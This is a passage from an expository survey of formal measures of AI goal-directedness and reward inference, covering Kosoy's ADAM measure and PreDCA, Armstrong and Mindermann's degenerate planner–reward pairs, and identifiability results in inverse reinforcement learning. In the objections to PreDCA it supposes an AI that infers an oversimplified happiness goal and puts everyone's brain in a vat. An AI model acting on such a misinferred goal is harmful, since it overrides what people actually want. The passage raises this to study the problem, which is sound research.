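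Multiplying works better, at least for these two factors. If each level has one starting point, multiplying the share of levels in which the policy succeeds by its average efficiency in those levels gives its average efficiency across all levels, with failures counted as 0. In the original eight levels, the product is 1 for the right-hand end, 0.75 for "either" and 0.5 for the coin. In the altered example, the right-hand end still scores higher than "either", by 0.88 to 0.81. The product is easy to interpret and needs no weights, but it leaves out simplicity and does not adjust for some goals being easier to achieve.

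The single score that Everitt and colleagues use for language models also needs no weights, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 can still be interpreted. A negative score means that the model did worse than random, and a score above 1 suggests that the researchers misjudged its abilities.

The most systematic way to combine the criteria is to calculate the probability of each goal given the behaviour. The observer first weights each goal by its simplicity, halving the weight for every extra bit needed to describe the goal. The observer then multiplies this weight by the probability of the observed actions if the policy were pursuing that goal. Generalisation and efficiency affect this probability, which is lower when the policy misses the goal or approaches it by detours.

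Suppose the policy can move only left or right, and in the four of the original eight levels where the coin is not at the end, it is 5 steps to the left of the start. Suppose also that the policy moves towards its nearest target 90% of the time. If the goal were "either", the first three steps to the right in each of these four levels would be mistakes, because the coin would still be closer than the end. Each of these 12 mistakes is nine times less probable than a correct step, so the actions are 9^12, or about 280 billion, times more probable if the goal is the right-hand end than if it is "either".

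The method also gives "the right-hand end or win at chess" a lower probability than "the right-hand end". None of the levels includes a chessboard, so both goals predict the actions equally well, but the longer one takes more bits to describe. If it takes 20 more bits, its probability is about a million times lower.

It also gives a way to tell when a combined goal stops explaining behaviour and merely records it. In the altered example, the policy takes 5 steps to the coin in one level, and these count as mistakes if its goal is the right-hand end. A goal that makes an exception for this level removes the mistakes and makes the actions 9^5 times more probable, which is worth about 16 bits. Picking out one level in eight takes 3 bits, and describing the exception takes some more. If the total is under 16 bits, the exception is worth including. This limit would be lower if mistakes were assumed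 to be more frequent.

These probabilities add up to 1 over the list of goals, whereas *Focus* points out that a policy can have maximal focus on several goals at once. Comparing the goals with each other in this way solves much of the problem of wider goals. However, one goal can have a probability near 1 even when every goal on the list predicts the behaviour badly, as can happen when the right one is missing. More data makes this worse, because an observer who knows the complete behaviour in a vast number of environments will be almost certain of whichever goal fits slightly better than the others, even if the policy pursues it only weakly. The probability is therefore useful for choosing between goals, but the observer still needs something like the product of success and efficiency to judge how well the chosen goal fits.

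## Kosoy's measure: achievement weighed against the complexity of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, proposes a single number for comparing goals and judging how well the best one fits a policy. She calls it goal-directed intelligence, or g. It rises with how hard the policy's results are to match and falls with how much an observer must specify to make those results count as success.

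To claim that a policy π pursues a goal, the observer must supply a utility function U and a prior ζ. The prior assigns a probability to each environment that π might be in, and represents the beliefs attributed to π. Together, U and ζ determine the expected utility of every policy. The measure g is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, minus the complexity of U and ζ together. A large g means that doing as well as π requires a policy far more complex than the description of the goal and beliefs.

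In symbols, π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζ[U | π′] ≥ E_ζ[U | π], then K(π′) ≥ K(U) + cost(ζ) + g.

Suppose the goal takes 20 bits to describe, the beliefs take 10, and the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 530. Then g is at least 500. g doesn't depend directly on the length of π. If π takes 2,000 bits because it is full of arbitrary detours, the extra bits don't raise g, because a simpler policy does just as well. This avoids the problem that detours cause for Shimi's rule.

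### Hiding the policy in the goal or in the beliefs

A utility function tailored to the policy scores poorly under this definition. Since π does as well as itself, g can never exceed K(π) − K(U) − cost(ζ). A utility function that rewards doing exactly what π does takes about as many bits to describe as π, so its g is about zero.

An observer could instead choose a short goal, such as "be comfortable", and encode the policy in the agent's beliefs ζ. McGregor and colleagues showed that any deterministic policy is the only optimal one in a world where every deviation from it makes success impossible. Kosoy's original definition sets cost(ζ) to the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ), where ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior. The divergence is infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows, so the observer can't explain π by saying that the agent is certain any deviation would lead to failure.

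Kosoy intended this penalty to stop anyone from encoding the policy in the prior, but as written it doesn't. Suppose a policy makes a patternless sequence of 1,000 moves to the left or right. ζ can give a probability of 1023/1024 to a world where making exactly these moves brings a utility of 1 and any deviation brings 0, and the remaining 1/1024 to ζ₀. The divergence is then at most log₂ 1024, or 10 bits, regardless of the number of moves. A policy that deviates has an expected utility of at most 1/1024, so only policies that make all 1,000 moves can match the original, and they take about 1,000 bits to describe. If the goal takes 20 bits, the original policy gets a g of about 970. This also conflicts with Kosoy's conjecture that chance is unlikely to produce intelligence, since choosing the moves by 1,000 coin tosses would almost always produce a policy with a similarly high g.

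*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research, gives a version that avoids the problem. She now calls the measure ADAM, for algorithmic descriptive agency measure. The prior is Solomonoff's prior for some universal machine M, which is in effect a programming language, and the observer has to pay for describing M:

g(π) = highest value over U and M of [lowest K(π′) among policies that do at least as well as π − K(U, M)].

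K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M. The world that punishes deviation is likely under this prior only if it has a short program on M, which requires building the 1,000 moves into M. K(U, M) then rises to about 1,000 bits, and g falls to about zero. This version therefore defeats both tricks in the same way, by counting the bits needed to specify the policy wherever the observer hides it.

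Kosoy's measure also depends less on the choice of language than an earlier one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected utility under Solomonoff's prior. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, gets the highest possible score on their measure. Kosoy notes that in some languages AIXI repeats one action for ever, because its prior gives a high probability that any other action leads to an inescapable hell. In Kosoy's measure, changing the language used to measure K changes g only by a constant. That constant hardly matters for a policy with a g of many thousands, but it could decide the result for a thermostat. Kosoy accepts that very simple things have no clear goal, and says there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock.

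### Two ways round the search problem

A short program can find an optimal policy by searching, so the description of an optimal policy need only be slightly longer than the description of its goal and environments. If this were always true, g could never exceed the length of the search program. Kosoy has two ways around this limit.

One is to count computation as part of complexity. Her measure is a weighted sum of the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to prepare the policy, and the time and memory the policy needs to run, with the times entering as logarithms. The logarithms are there so that searching through n bits of possibilities adds about as much complexity as writing down n bits. For example, a lookup table for a 10-by-10 maze takes 200 bits, so there are 2^200 such tables. Trying them all takes at least 2^200 steps, which adds at least 200 bits of complexity if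 the logarithm of preparation time has a weight of 1. The search then adds at least as much complexity as writing out the best table.

A policy therefore gets a high g only if succeeding at its goal takes what Kosoy calls "hard work". Mazes don't qualify, because a routine that starts at the exit and works outwards finds the shortest route from every square in a few hundred steps, which adds only about 9 bits to the length of a short program. Go is a better candidate, both here and under the similar condition that follows from Orseau and colleagues' correction for running time.

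This makes g a poor test of whether a system has a goal. A high g is good evidence of a goal, but a low g may only mean that the goal is easy. For example, a mouse that always walks straight to the cheese in an empty room is clearly after the cheese, but its g is close to zero because a very simple policy does just as well. Kosoy's name for the measure appropriately includes the word "intelligence".

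Kosoy later realised that the definition also works without a penalty for computation. This is because Solomonoff's prior, although made up of computable environments, is itself uncomputable, so no program can carry out the search exactly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that AIXI, which no computable policy can match, has an infinite g. For a computable policy, g is at most about K(π). Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

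One reader doubted that this version, which ignores computation, would give high scores to the right programs. A program can approximate AIXI by searching within a limit of n steps, and its length is roughly K(U) + K(n) + c, where c is the length of the search instructions. Even an enormous n, such as 10^(10^10), can have a very short description, so the program could pursue U extremely well and still score at most about K(n) + c for U. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and expects this version to be only a toy model. A measure for real systems therefore has to take computation into account.

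### What a higher score implies

If two policies get their scores from the same goal and beliefs, the one with the higher g also has the higher expected utility. Kosoy gave a short proof of this to the three reviewers behind the five tests. Suppose the goal and beliefs together take 30 bits to describe, and the policies have scores of 500 and 300. Then no policy shorter than 530 bits does as well as the first, but some policy of about 330 bits does at least as well as the second. That shorter policy does worse than the first, so the second policy does too.

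Conversely, a better policy never scores lower for the same goal, but it may score the same if the simplest policy that matches the worse one also matches the better one. For a fixed goal, g therefore ranks policies by expected utility, with some ties, on a scale measured in bits.

The reviewers concluded that the measure ties goal-directedness closely to efficiency, as one of their tests requires. They were less sure about explainability, because they expected a policy that is easy to explain by a goal to have a short description, whereas Kosoy's definition sets only a minimum for the policy's complexity and lets it grow with g. But a goal is most useful as an explanation when the policy is complicated and the goal is short, as with AlphaGo. A short policy needs no goal to explain it, so it seems right for the measure to rise with the gap between the policy's complexity and the goal's. The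 definition doesn't require far-sightedness, so a policy could score highly for a goal that it reaches in one difficult step.

### The wrapper objection

Another reader suspected that the triviality result still applied. A reward function can be defined from any policy by rewarding only what that policy would do, so it seemed that every policy maximises some reward function hardly more complex than the policy itself.

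Kosoy answered that her measure gives this reward function a low g because the difference is small. A reward function gets a high g only if it is much simpler than the policy.

The reader then asked how the policy could ever be much more complex than the reward function, since the wrapper turns any shorter description of the reward function into an equally short description of the policy. Kosoy agreed that this is true of the wrapped reward function, but said it need not be true of other reward functions.

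The definition requires only one suitable goal, so a goal that fails doesn't matter. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and its wrapped reward function takes 1,005, so that explanation scores −5. If the same policy also wins a game whose rules take 50 bits, and no policy under 900 bits plays as well, then the goal of winning scores 850, minus the bits needed to describe the beliefs. A patternless policy also has a wrapped reward function, but it should have no alternative goal that scores much better.

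### Whether intelligent policies have nearly unique goals

A high g shows that some goal explains the policy well, but other goals might explain it equally well. Kosoy conjectured that this matters less as g increases. If a policy has a very high g for two different pairs of goal and beliefs, then an optimal policy for the second pair should do almost as well as possible on the first goal, judged by the first beliefs. She presented this as the opposite of the view that preferences can't be deduced from behaviour alone, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have supported with a theorem.

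One reader objected that the conjecture would not identify the utility function, because two different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she was not necessarily trying to identify it. She wanted to produce behaviour that achieves the unknown goal well. In particular, she wanted to start from a policy that is optimal for a system with limited computing power and find one that is optimal for a system with more. If the conjecture were true, it wouldn't matter much for this purpose which of the rival goals the observer chose. But Kosoy added that she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might work.

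*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a narrower conjecture, which fixes the beliefs and considers only policies that are perfectly optimal under Solomonoff's prior. Under this conjecture, if such a policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then around any complete history the two functions differ at most by rescaling and an added constant.

A reader asked whether cubing all the utilities would be a counterexample, since it keeps outcomes in the same order. Kosoy explained that it wouldn't, because cubing changes expected values. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.5 is better than a 40% chance of 1, but after cubing, the guaranteed option is worth 0.125 and the gamble is worth 0.4.

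The same reader then asked about changes far from anything the policy does, such as giving a strange Go position a value of −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that this shows the conjecture is false as stated. If the policy never chooses some action, the utility of everything that follows that action can be set to 0. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this cannot make the action more attractive, and the same policy is still optimal. She has since marked the conjecture as false, but left open that other versions may be true.

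The counterexample shows a limit on what an observer can learn from even a perfect policy. If a policy never opens a certain door, the observer learns that what lies behind it is no better for the policy's goal than the alternatives, but not whether it is slightly worse or terrible. This difference could matter a great deal if something later forced the door open.

When the beliefs are also unknown, behaviour is ambiguous in another way. Suppose someone always takes an umbrella. They may think that there is a 20% chance of rain and that getting wet would lower their utility by 10 units, or that there is a 40% chance and getting wet would lower it by 5. The expected loss is 2 units either way, so they would accept the same inconvenience to avoid it. Kosoy suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility, because the decision depends only on that.

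### Dividing simplicity by chance

Kosoy later used a closely related rule in an alignment proposal called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI would look for agents that could have prevented it from existing, work out which of them is its user, infer what the user wants and then pursue that. The explainer *PreDCA* gives the rule for the inference. The probability of a utility function U is proportional to

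2^(−K(U)) ÷ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the user's policy).

So a goal gains weight if it is simple and if few random policies would achieve it as well as the user does. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a score in bits:

score(U) = log₂(1 ÷ chance) − K(U).

Suppose a policy consists of 60 two-way choices, with 2^60 equally likely possibilities, and the observer considers three goals.

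| Goal | Description | Policies that do as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple target | 10 bits | 1 in 2^20 | 20 − 10 = +10 |
| Do exactly what this policy does | 60 bits | 1 in 2^60 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Anything at all | 1 bit | All | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The weights are 1,024, 1 and 0.5, so if these are the only candidates, the simple target has a probability of about 99.9%. The copy of the policy is extremely hard to achieve by chance, but the length of its description cancels that advantage. "Anything at all" has a very short description but gets little weight because every policy achieves it.

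The explainer at first had the comparison backwards, dividing by the chance that a random policy does no better than the user's. That would make "anything at all" beat the simple target by about 512 to 1, because the target's chance would be almost 1 and only its longer description would count against it. A reader noticed the error, which arose because Kosoy works with losses, where lower numbers are better. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel correctly count the random policies whose loss is no higher than the agent's. The explainer's formula is now correct, but the accompanying text still refers to policies with worse utility.

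The rule resembles the Bayesian method, but assumes a different kind of imperfection. It treats the user's policy as if a quantiliser had chosen it, and for each goal it sets the quantiliser's fraction q to the share of policies that do at least as well as the user's. The probability that this quantiliser chooses the user's policy is the policy's ordinary probability divided by q. Since the ordinary probability is the same for every goal, this probability differs between goals only because q does. Because q is calculated from the user's policy, the observer doesn't need to know in advance how competent the user is.

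Like the Bayesian method, the rule penalises goals such as "the right-hand end or the top left corner", because they take longer to describe and random policies achieve them more often.

### Which random policies

The result depends on what "random" means. One reader of *PreDCA* pointed out that if all sequences of actions are equally likely, the rule may identify the user's goal as acting exactly like a copy of their own brain.

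Suppose a 60-bit program generates 1,000 two-way choices. The chance of matching them all at random is 1 in 2^1000, but the goal of copying the program takes only about 60 bits, so it scores +940. A 10-bit goal that one sequence in 2^500 achieves as well as the program does would score only +490. Copying scores higher only when the policy has a description much shorter than the list of its actions. Another reader thought the problem would arise even without a short description, because each extra action adds one symbol to the goal and makes a match several times less likely. But with four possible actions, specifying one more takes 2 bits and makes a match four times less likely, which is also worth 2 bits, so the score stays the same. The problem is still serious, because nearly any system that runs a program for long enough has such a short description.

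Kosoy and Appel recommend giving simpler policies a higher probability in the random draw, which fixes this problem. A policy with a 60-bit program then has a probability of about 1 in 2^60, so the goal of copying it scores about zero again. If the policies that do as well at the 10-bit goal have a combined probability of 1 in 2^40, that goal scores 40 − 10 = +30.

But this brings back the search problem. One of the programs that might be drawn contains the goal and searches for the best way to achieve it. If the goal takes 10 bits, the environments 15 and the search instructions 20, this program has a probability of about 1 in 2^45. The goal can then score at most about +35 (45 minus its own 10 bits), however difficult it is. A goal of 100 bits would have the same limit, because the extra 90 bits would also lengthen the search program. So when a policy pursues its goal perfectly, the preference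 for short goals can largely disappear. Making programs less likely the more computation they use would avoid this, since the search program may have to run for a very long time.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a version of the agency measure based on this rule, which subtracts the complexity of the goal and the machine from log₂(1 ÷ chance). This version can't exceed ADAM by more than a constant. If a policy of k bits does as well as π, a random policy has at least about a 1 in 2^k chance of doing as well, so log₂(1 ÷ chance) is at most about k. The chance can be higher if many longer policies also do as well, and this version then gives a lower score. Kosoy doesn't know whether the two versions always agree up to a constant. She slightly prefers ADAM because she can prove more about it.

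### Objections to the rule

The rule gives a bit of simplicity the same weight as a bit of improbability. Researchers who adapted it in 2022 doubted that this weighting was right, and suggested finding a better one by testing on simpler agents whose goals are known. The weighting can change which goal the rule selects. In the example with three goals, suppose each bit of improbability counts w times as much as a bit of simplicity. The rule selects the simple target if w is between 0.45 and 1.25, the copy of the policy if w is higher, and "anything at all" if w is lower.

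Equal weighting can be justified, though, because it follows from treating the policy as a quantiliser's choice and halving a goal's prior probability for each extra bit of complexity. Justifying any other weight would require a different account of how systems choose or how common complicated goals are.

A reader of *PreDCA* raised a more worrying objection, about what people would want if they were wiser. Suppose U₁ values happiness as measured by certain brain chemicals, and U₂ values happiness in a fuller sense that excludes being a contented brain in a vat. U₁ is probably simpler. Compared with random policies, an ordinary person's behaviour may do about equally well by both, so the rule would favour U₁. If U₂ took 50 more bits to specify, it would be about a quadrillion times less likely under the rule. An AI that acted on the goal it inferred this way might then put everyone's brain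 in a vat.

The person's complete behaviour includes what they would do if offered the vat, and many people would refuse, which counts against U₁ and in favour of U₂. But the rule compares average results over all the environments in the prior, and such offers may be too rare to change the averages much. The two goals lead to almost the same actions in ordinary life, so the rule has little evidence for choosing between them, even though the choice would greatly change what a powerful AI does.

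Another reader asked how the rule could run on a physical computer, since no program can compute K in general. The answer was that the AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses, using a method such as logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. That may work in principle, but the AI's view of the user's goal would then depend on how good its guesses were at the time.

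### Doing better than the person being imitated

Kosoy has renamed PreDCA twice, first to physicalist superimitation and then to computational superimitation. A superimitator infers another agent's goals from its policy and pursues them much more effectively than that agent did. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called the proposal informal and pointed out a difficulty with inferring the goals. An observer can presumably identify a utility function almost exactly only when g is extremely high, but an agent with such a high g is already close to optimal, so there is little left to improve. If g is lower, errors in the inferred goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

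She suggests giving the superimitator an advantage over the original. It could have more actions available or observe more, but she finds this somewhat disappointing because the AI would then surpass people only by being better connected to the world, not by thinking better. She prefers to give it faster computing hardware, so that it can run calculations the original could not.

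## Why several goals can fit the same behaviour

Someone who loses at chess to a child may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. To infer the player's goal from the moves, an observer has to assume something about how well the player chooses them. Most of the criteria so far assume that a policy is at least moderately good at achieving its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what happens without that assumption. The paper is about people, who often choose badly, but its proofs apply to any deterministic policy.

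### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an actor by a reward function R and a planner p. R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all the actor's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the policy π completely but sees neither R nor p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

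Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π and reward function R, a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives will return π when given R. An AI meant to serve the actor would have no safe choice of policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that for any policy the AI might follow, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

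The usual way to avoid results of this kind is to prefer simple explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the description complexity of the whole pair, K(p, R), and ask which compatible pairs are simplest. They consider three degenerate pairs that nobody would accept as an account of what a person wants.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
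| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

The greedy pair uses the made-to-measure function from the triviality proof. All three pairs are easy to construct from any other compatible pair, including one that describes the actor correctly. A short program applies p to R, which gives π, and then wraps π in one of the three forms. If these operations take at most c bits, then

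K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c.

This also holds for the simplest compatible pair, so the degenerate pairs are all within c bits of the minimum. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits.

A similar construction reverses what the actor wants by replacing R with −R, and p with a planner that flips the sign of any reward function before applying p to it. The two changes cancel, so the policy stays the same. An actor that skilfully collects coins can therefore also be described as one that hates coins and always acts against its own interests. Making the same two changes again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c.

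### What is proved and what is only argued

These proofs assume a programming language with short basic operations. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could give the correct pair the description "0" and make every other pair's description enormous. They call a language reasonable if c is intuitively small, but do not specify what counts as small.

Even in a reasonable language, a pair within c bits of the minimum may not be the simplest. The correct pair might be the shortest, with the degenerate pairs each 100 bits longer. A prior that halves the weight for every extra bit would then make each degenerate pair 2^100 times less probable than the correct one. To show that simplicity selects a wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the correct pair to be well above the minimum. They conjecture that it is and support this with informal arguments.

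One argument is that an accurate account of a person must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about which choices are rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements, so selecting one account takes information that the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that for thousands of years people have looked for a simple way to separate preferences from errors without finding one.

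These arguments are much weaker than the proofs. The conjecture requires the correct pair to be longer than the shortest description of the policy, but the effect on chocolate is part of the policy too, so the policy itself is complex. If people's behaviour really comes from preferences and biased planning, describing those may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. Extra information also doesn't always make a description longer. A program that calculates the positions of the planets from Newton's laws also implies where they would be if the Sun were heavier, but it is far shorter than a table of the positions.

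One critic pointed out that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics, because physicists could also choose a degenerate pair, with an empty universe as the initial condition and a "law" that lists everything that happens afterwards. One reply was that the universe probably does run on simple laws, whereas people may have no separate reward function for a planner to work on. The shortest description of a person might then not divide into a planner and a reward, and any division would take extra bits.

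The conjecture is less plausible for simple artificial policies. If a policy always takes the shortest route out of a maze, probably no description of it is much shorter than a search routine plus a rule for recognising exits. Language models make varied and systematic errors, so the arguments about human bias may apply better to them than to simple policies.

The reversed reward is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. The descriptions of the coin lover and the incompetent coin hater may differ by only the few bits needed for two minus signs, and a language designed around penalties instead of rewards could make the coin hater's description the shorter one. Simplicity therefore gives at best a weak and arbitrary reason for choosing between opposite goals.

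Other measures of simplicity don't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair stays near minimum complexity even when the measure penalises running time, because its planner only runs π. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to check every action, but if it can read the reward function's code, it can find π there and run it directly. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half the states and the greedy pair in the rest.

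### When the observer knows the planner

Suppose the observer does know how the actor chooses, and knows that it chooses optimally. Ng and Russell described every reward function that fits such a policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

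(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward that π will collect from each state. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving to each state next under π and under action a. The condition requires that taking action a once and then returning to π never leads to better states, on average, than following π throughout.

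Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, meets this condition because it makes every policy equally good, so no amount of observation can rule it out.

Another ambiguity is harder to see. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for states that end the run. Then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. This is potential shaping. When the discounted rewards are added up over a run, nearly all the extra terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Since this is the same for every route from that state, the best route doesn't change.

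For example, suppose a corridor has a left square, a middle square and an exit. The discount factor is 0.9, and the original reward is 1 for reaching the exit. The middle square has a potential of 10, and the others have a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left to middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Middle to left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Middle to exit | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |

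An optimal policy behaves identically under the original and shaped rewards, even though the shaped reward suggests a goal of reaching the middle and avoiding the exit. Going straight from the left square to the exit is worth 0.9 under both rewards (for the shaped reward, 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9). Turning back once on the way lowers the total to 0.729 under both.

### Which ambiguities matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of evidence leave ambiguous about the reward, even with unlimited data. It also identifies which uses of the inferred reward can tolerate that ambiguity.

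We can learn only which actions are best from an optimal policy, so we can't detect any change to the reward that leaves the best actions the same. We can learn more from a policy that makes mistakes. Suppose its choices follow the exponential rule from the maximum entropy measure, with a known β of 1. If it picks one option 73% of the time and the other 27%, the first must be worth about 1 unit more. An optimal policy would pick the first every time, whether it was worth 1 unit more or 100.

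For noisy policies of this kind, Skalse and colleagues prove that only two ambiguities remain. One is potential shaping. The other arises when an action has several possible results, because behaviour depends only on their average reward. If a lever delivers cheese or chocolate with equal probability, the rewards for cheese and chocolate could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 102 and −100, since each pair averages 1.

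The choice between candidate rewards doesn't matter to someone who only wants a policy that does well by the actor's reward in the same environment, because every candidate leads to an optimal policy there. It matters a great deal if the environment changes. If the lever starts to deliver only cheese, pressing it is worth 2, 0 or 102, depending on which candidate the observer chose. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose results have changed in probability, the inferred reward can have any average value in the new environment. This assumes that rewards can vary with the result of an action, as they do in the lever example.

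*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) similarly distinguishes between imitating an actor, which doesn't require knowing its true preferences, and understanding its motives, which does. An observer who wants to know what a policy will do after release also needs to know its true preferences.

### Learning more from changed environments

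Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities that no experiment can remove from those that a better experiment could. Multiplying every reward by 2, or adding 5 to all of them, never changes an optimal actor's behaviour, so they treat the resulting rewards as the same preferences in different units. In their example of an ambiguity that experiments can remove, an actor always takes a shortest path to square x of a maze. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can show that y matters to the actor. In another maze, the actor goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

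If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, a few environments are enough. The experimenter first pairs up the states and gives the actor two actions in each, one to stay and one to switch to the partner. The actor's choice shows which state of each pair is at least as good, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state. In every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. If the actor is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can adjust all the gambles at once, so each new environment halves the uncertainty about every state's value. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments would be enough.

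This requires an actor that is optimal in every environment and a non-constant reward that depends only on the state. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh could change the environment only by building walls in a 10 by 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many methods for choosing a reward misjudged at least one square by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible reduced the error effectively.

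*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing an actor in two environments can be enough to identify its reward function, up to a constant, if the actor is noisy in a known way. The actor maximises its reward plus a known multiple of the entropy of its choices, so it takes each action some of the time. In one environment with 100 states and four actions, the reward function has 400 numbers, but the policy supplies only 300 independent ones because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one unknown per state, namely the total reward the actor expects from there on. The paper proves that the observer can choose these 100 values freely, and that each choice gives exactly one reward function that fits.

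Goals are hard to tell apart because behaviour mixes what an action brings now with what it leads to later. Observing behaviour under a second discount factor can separate these two effects. In the corridor, an actor with a discount factor of 0.5 and the original reward still goes straight to the exit. With the shaped reward, going straight is worth 9 − 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, but moving back and forth between the left and middle squares for ever is worth about 5.33. The two rewards, which were indistinguishable at 0.9, therefore lead to different behaviour at 0.5.

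Cao and colleagues prove that two policies with the same reward but different discount factors, or in different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant if the two settings differ enough that the equations linking the policies leave nothing else free. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone observes the actor. For n states, a matrix built from the two environments must have rank 2n − 1. A 10 by 10 grid passed when moves went astray 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. It also passed when only the discount factor differed. In both cases, the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

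These theorems formally support the generalisation criterion by proving that behaviour in well-chosen new environments can rule out goals that behaviour in one environment can't. But changing the layout helps only because the reward cannot depend on where an action leads. If it can, potential shaping can change the reward without changing the optimal policies in any layout with the same discount factor.

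Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes something that changes independently of the actor and everything else, such as the weather, no number of environments determines the full reward. An actor might get a large bonus on sunny days, but the bonus never affects its choices because it can't change the weather. The observer may still be able to predict the actor's behaviour. In a grid with changing winds, watching optimal actors under four wind patterns was enough to work out the best policy for any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous. Restricting the set of possible rewards can also help identify the right one. In a model of a firm's investments with unpredictable productivity, the reward became fully identifiable once the observer knew that it was a weighted sum of three quantities, including sales and capital.

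The observer also has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried different pairs of discount factors in a toy domain with two actors and found, for each pair, a reward that reproduced the behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

The hardest condition for a trained policy to meet may be that it is optimal, or noisy in the assumed way, in every environment used. A policy that runs past a displaced coin because it can't recognise one against a new background would seem not to value coins. Using different discount factors is also difficult because it usually means training a separate policy for each, and two policies rewarded for the same thing might still learn different goals, such as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

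### Whether behaviour can support the assumptions

All these methods avoid the degenerate pairs by assuming something about the planner, the reward or both.

| Method | Assumption | What behaviour can show about it |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | The actor is optimal, and its reward depends only on the state | Choices in several mazes may contradict every such reward except a constant one |
| Cao and colleagues | The actor is noisy in a known way, with the same reward in both settings | Two policies may contradict every shared reward, but one policy alone never does |
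| Fixing a reference value | The observer knows the reward for one action in each state | Nothing, because other values fit the behaviour equally well |
| Learning the planner from examples | The actor plans in the same way in tasks where the observer knows its reward and in other tasks | Whether the learned planner predicts behaviour where the reward is known |

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses reference values of this kind to select one of the many rewards that fit the behaviour. Learning the planner from examples seems the most promising approach for modelling people, but Skalse and Abate report that an early study of it ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also requires known rewards to start from, which behaviour alone can't supply.

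So behaviour can refute some of these assumptions, but it can't confirm them. If an actor's choices in a thousand mazes fit a maximiser of R, they fit a minimiser of −R just as well. The maximum entropy measure has the same ambiguity, since it scores a mouse that avoids the cheese as highly as one that finds it.

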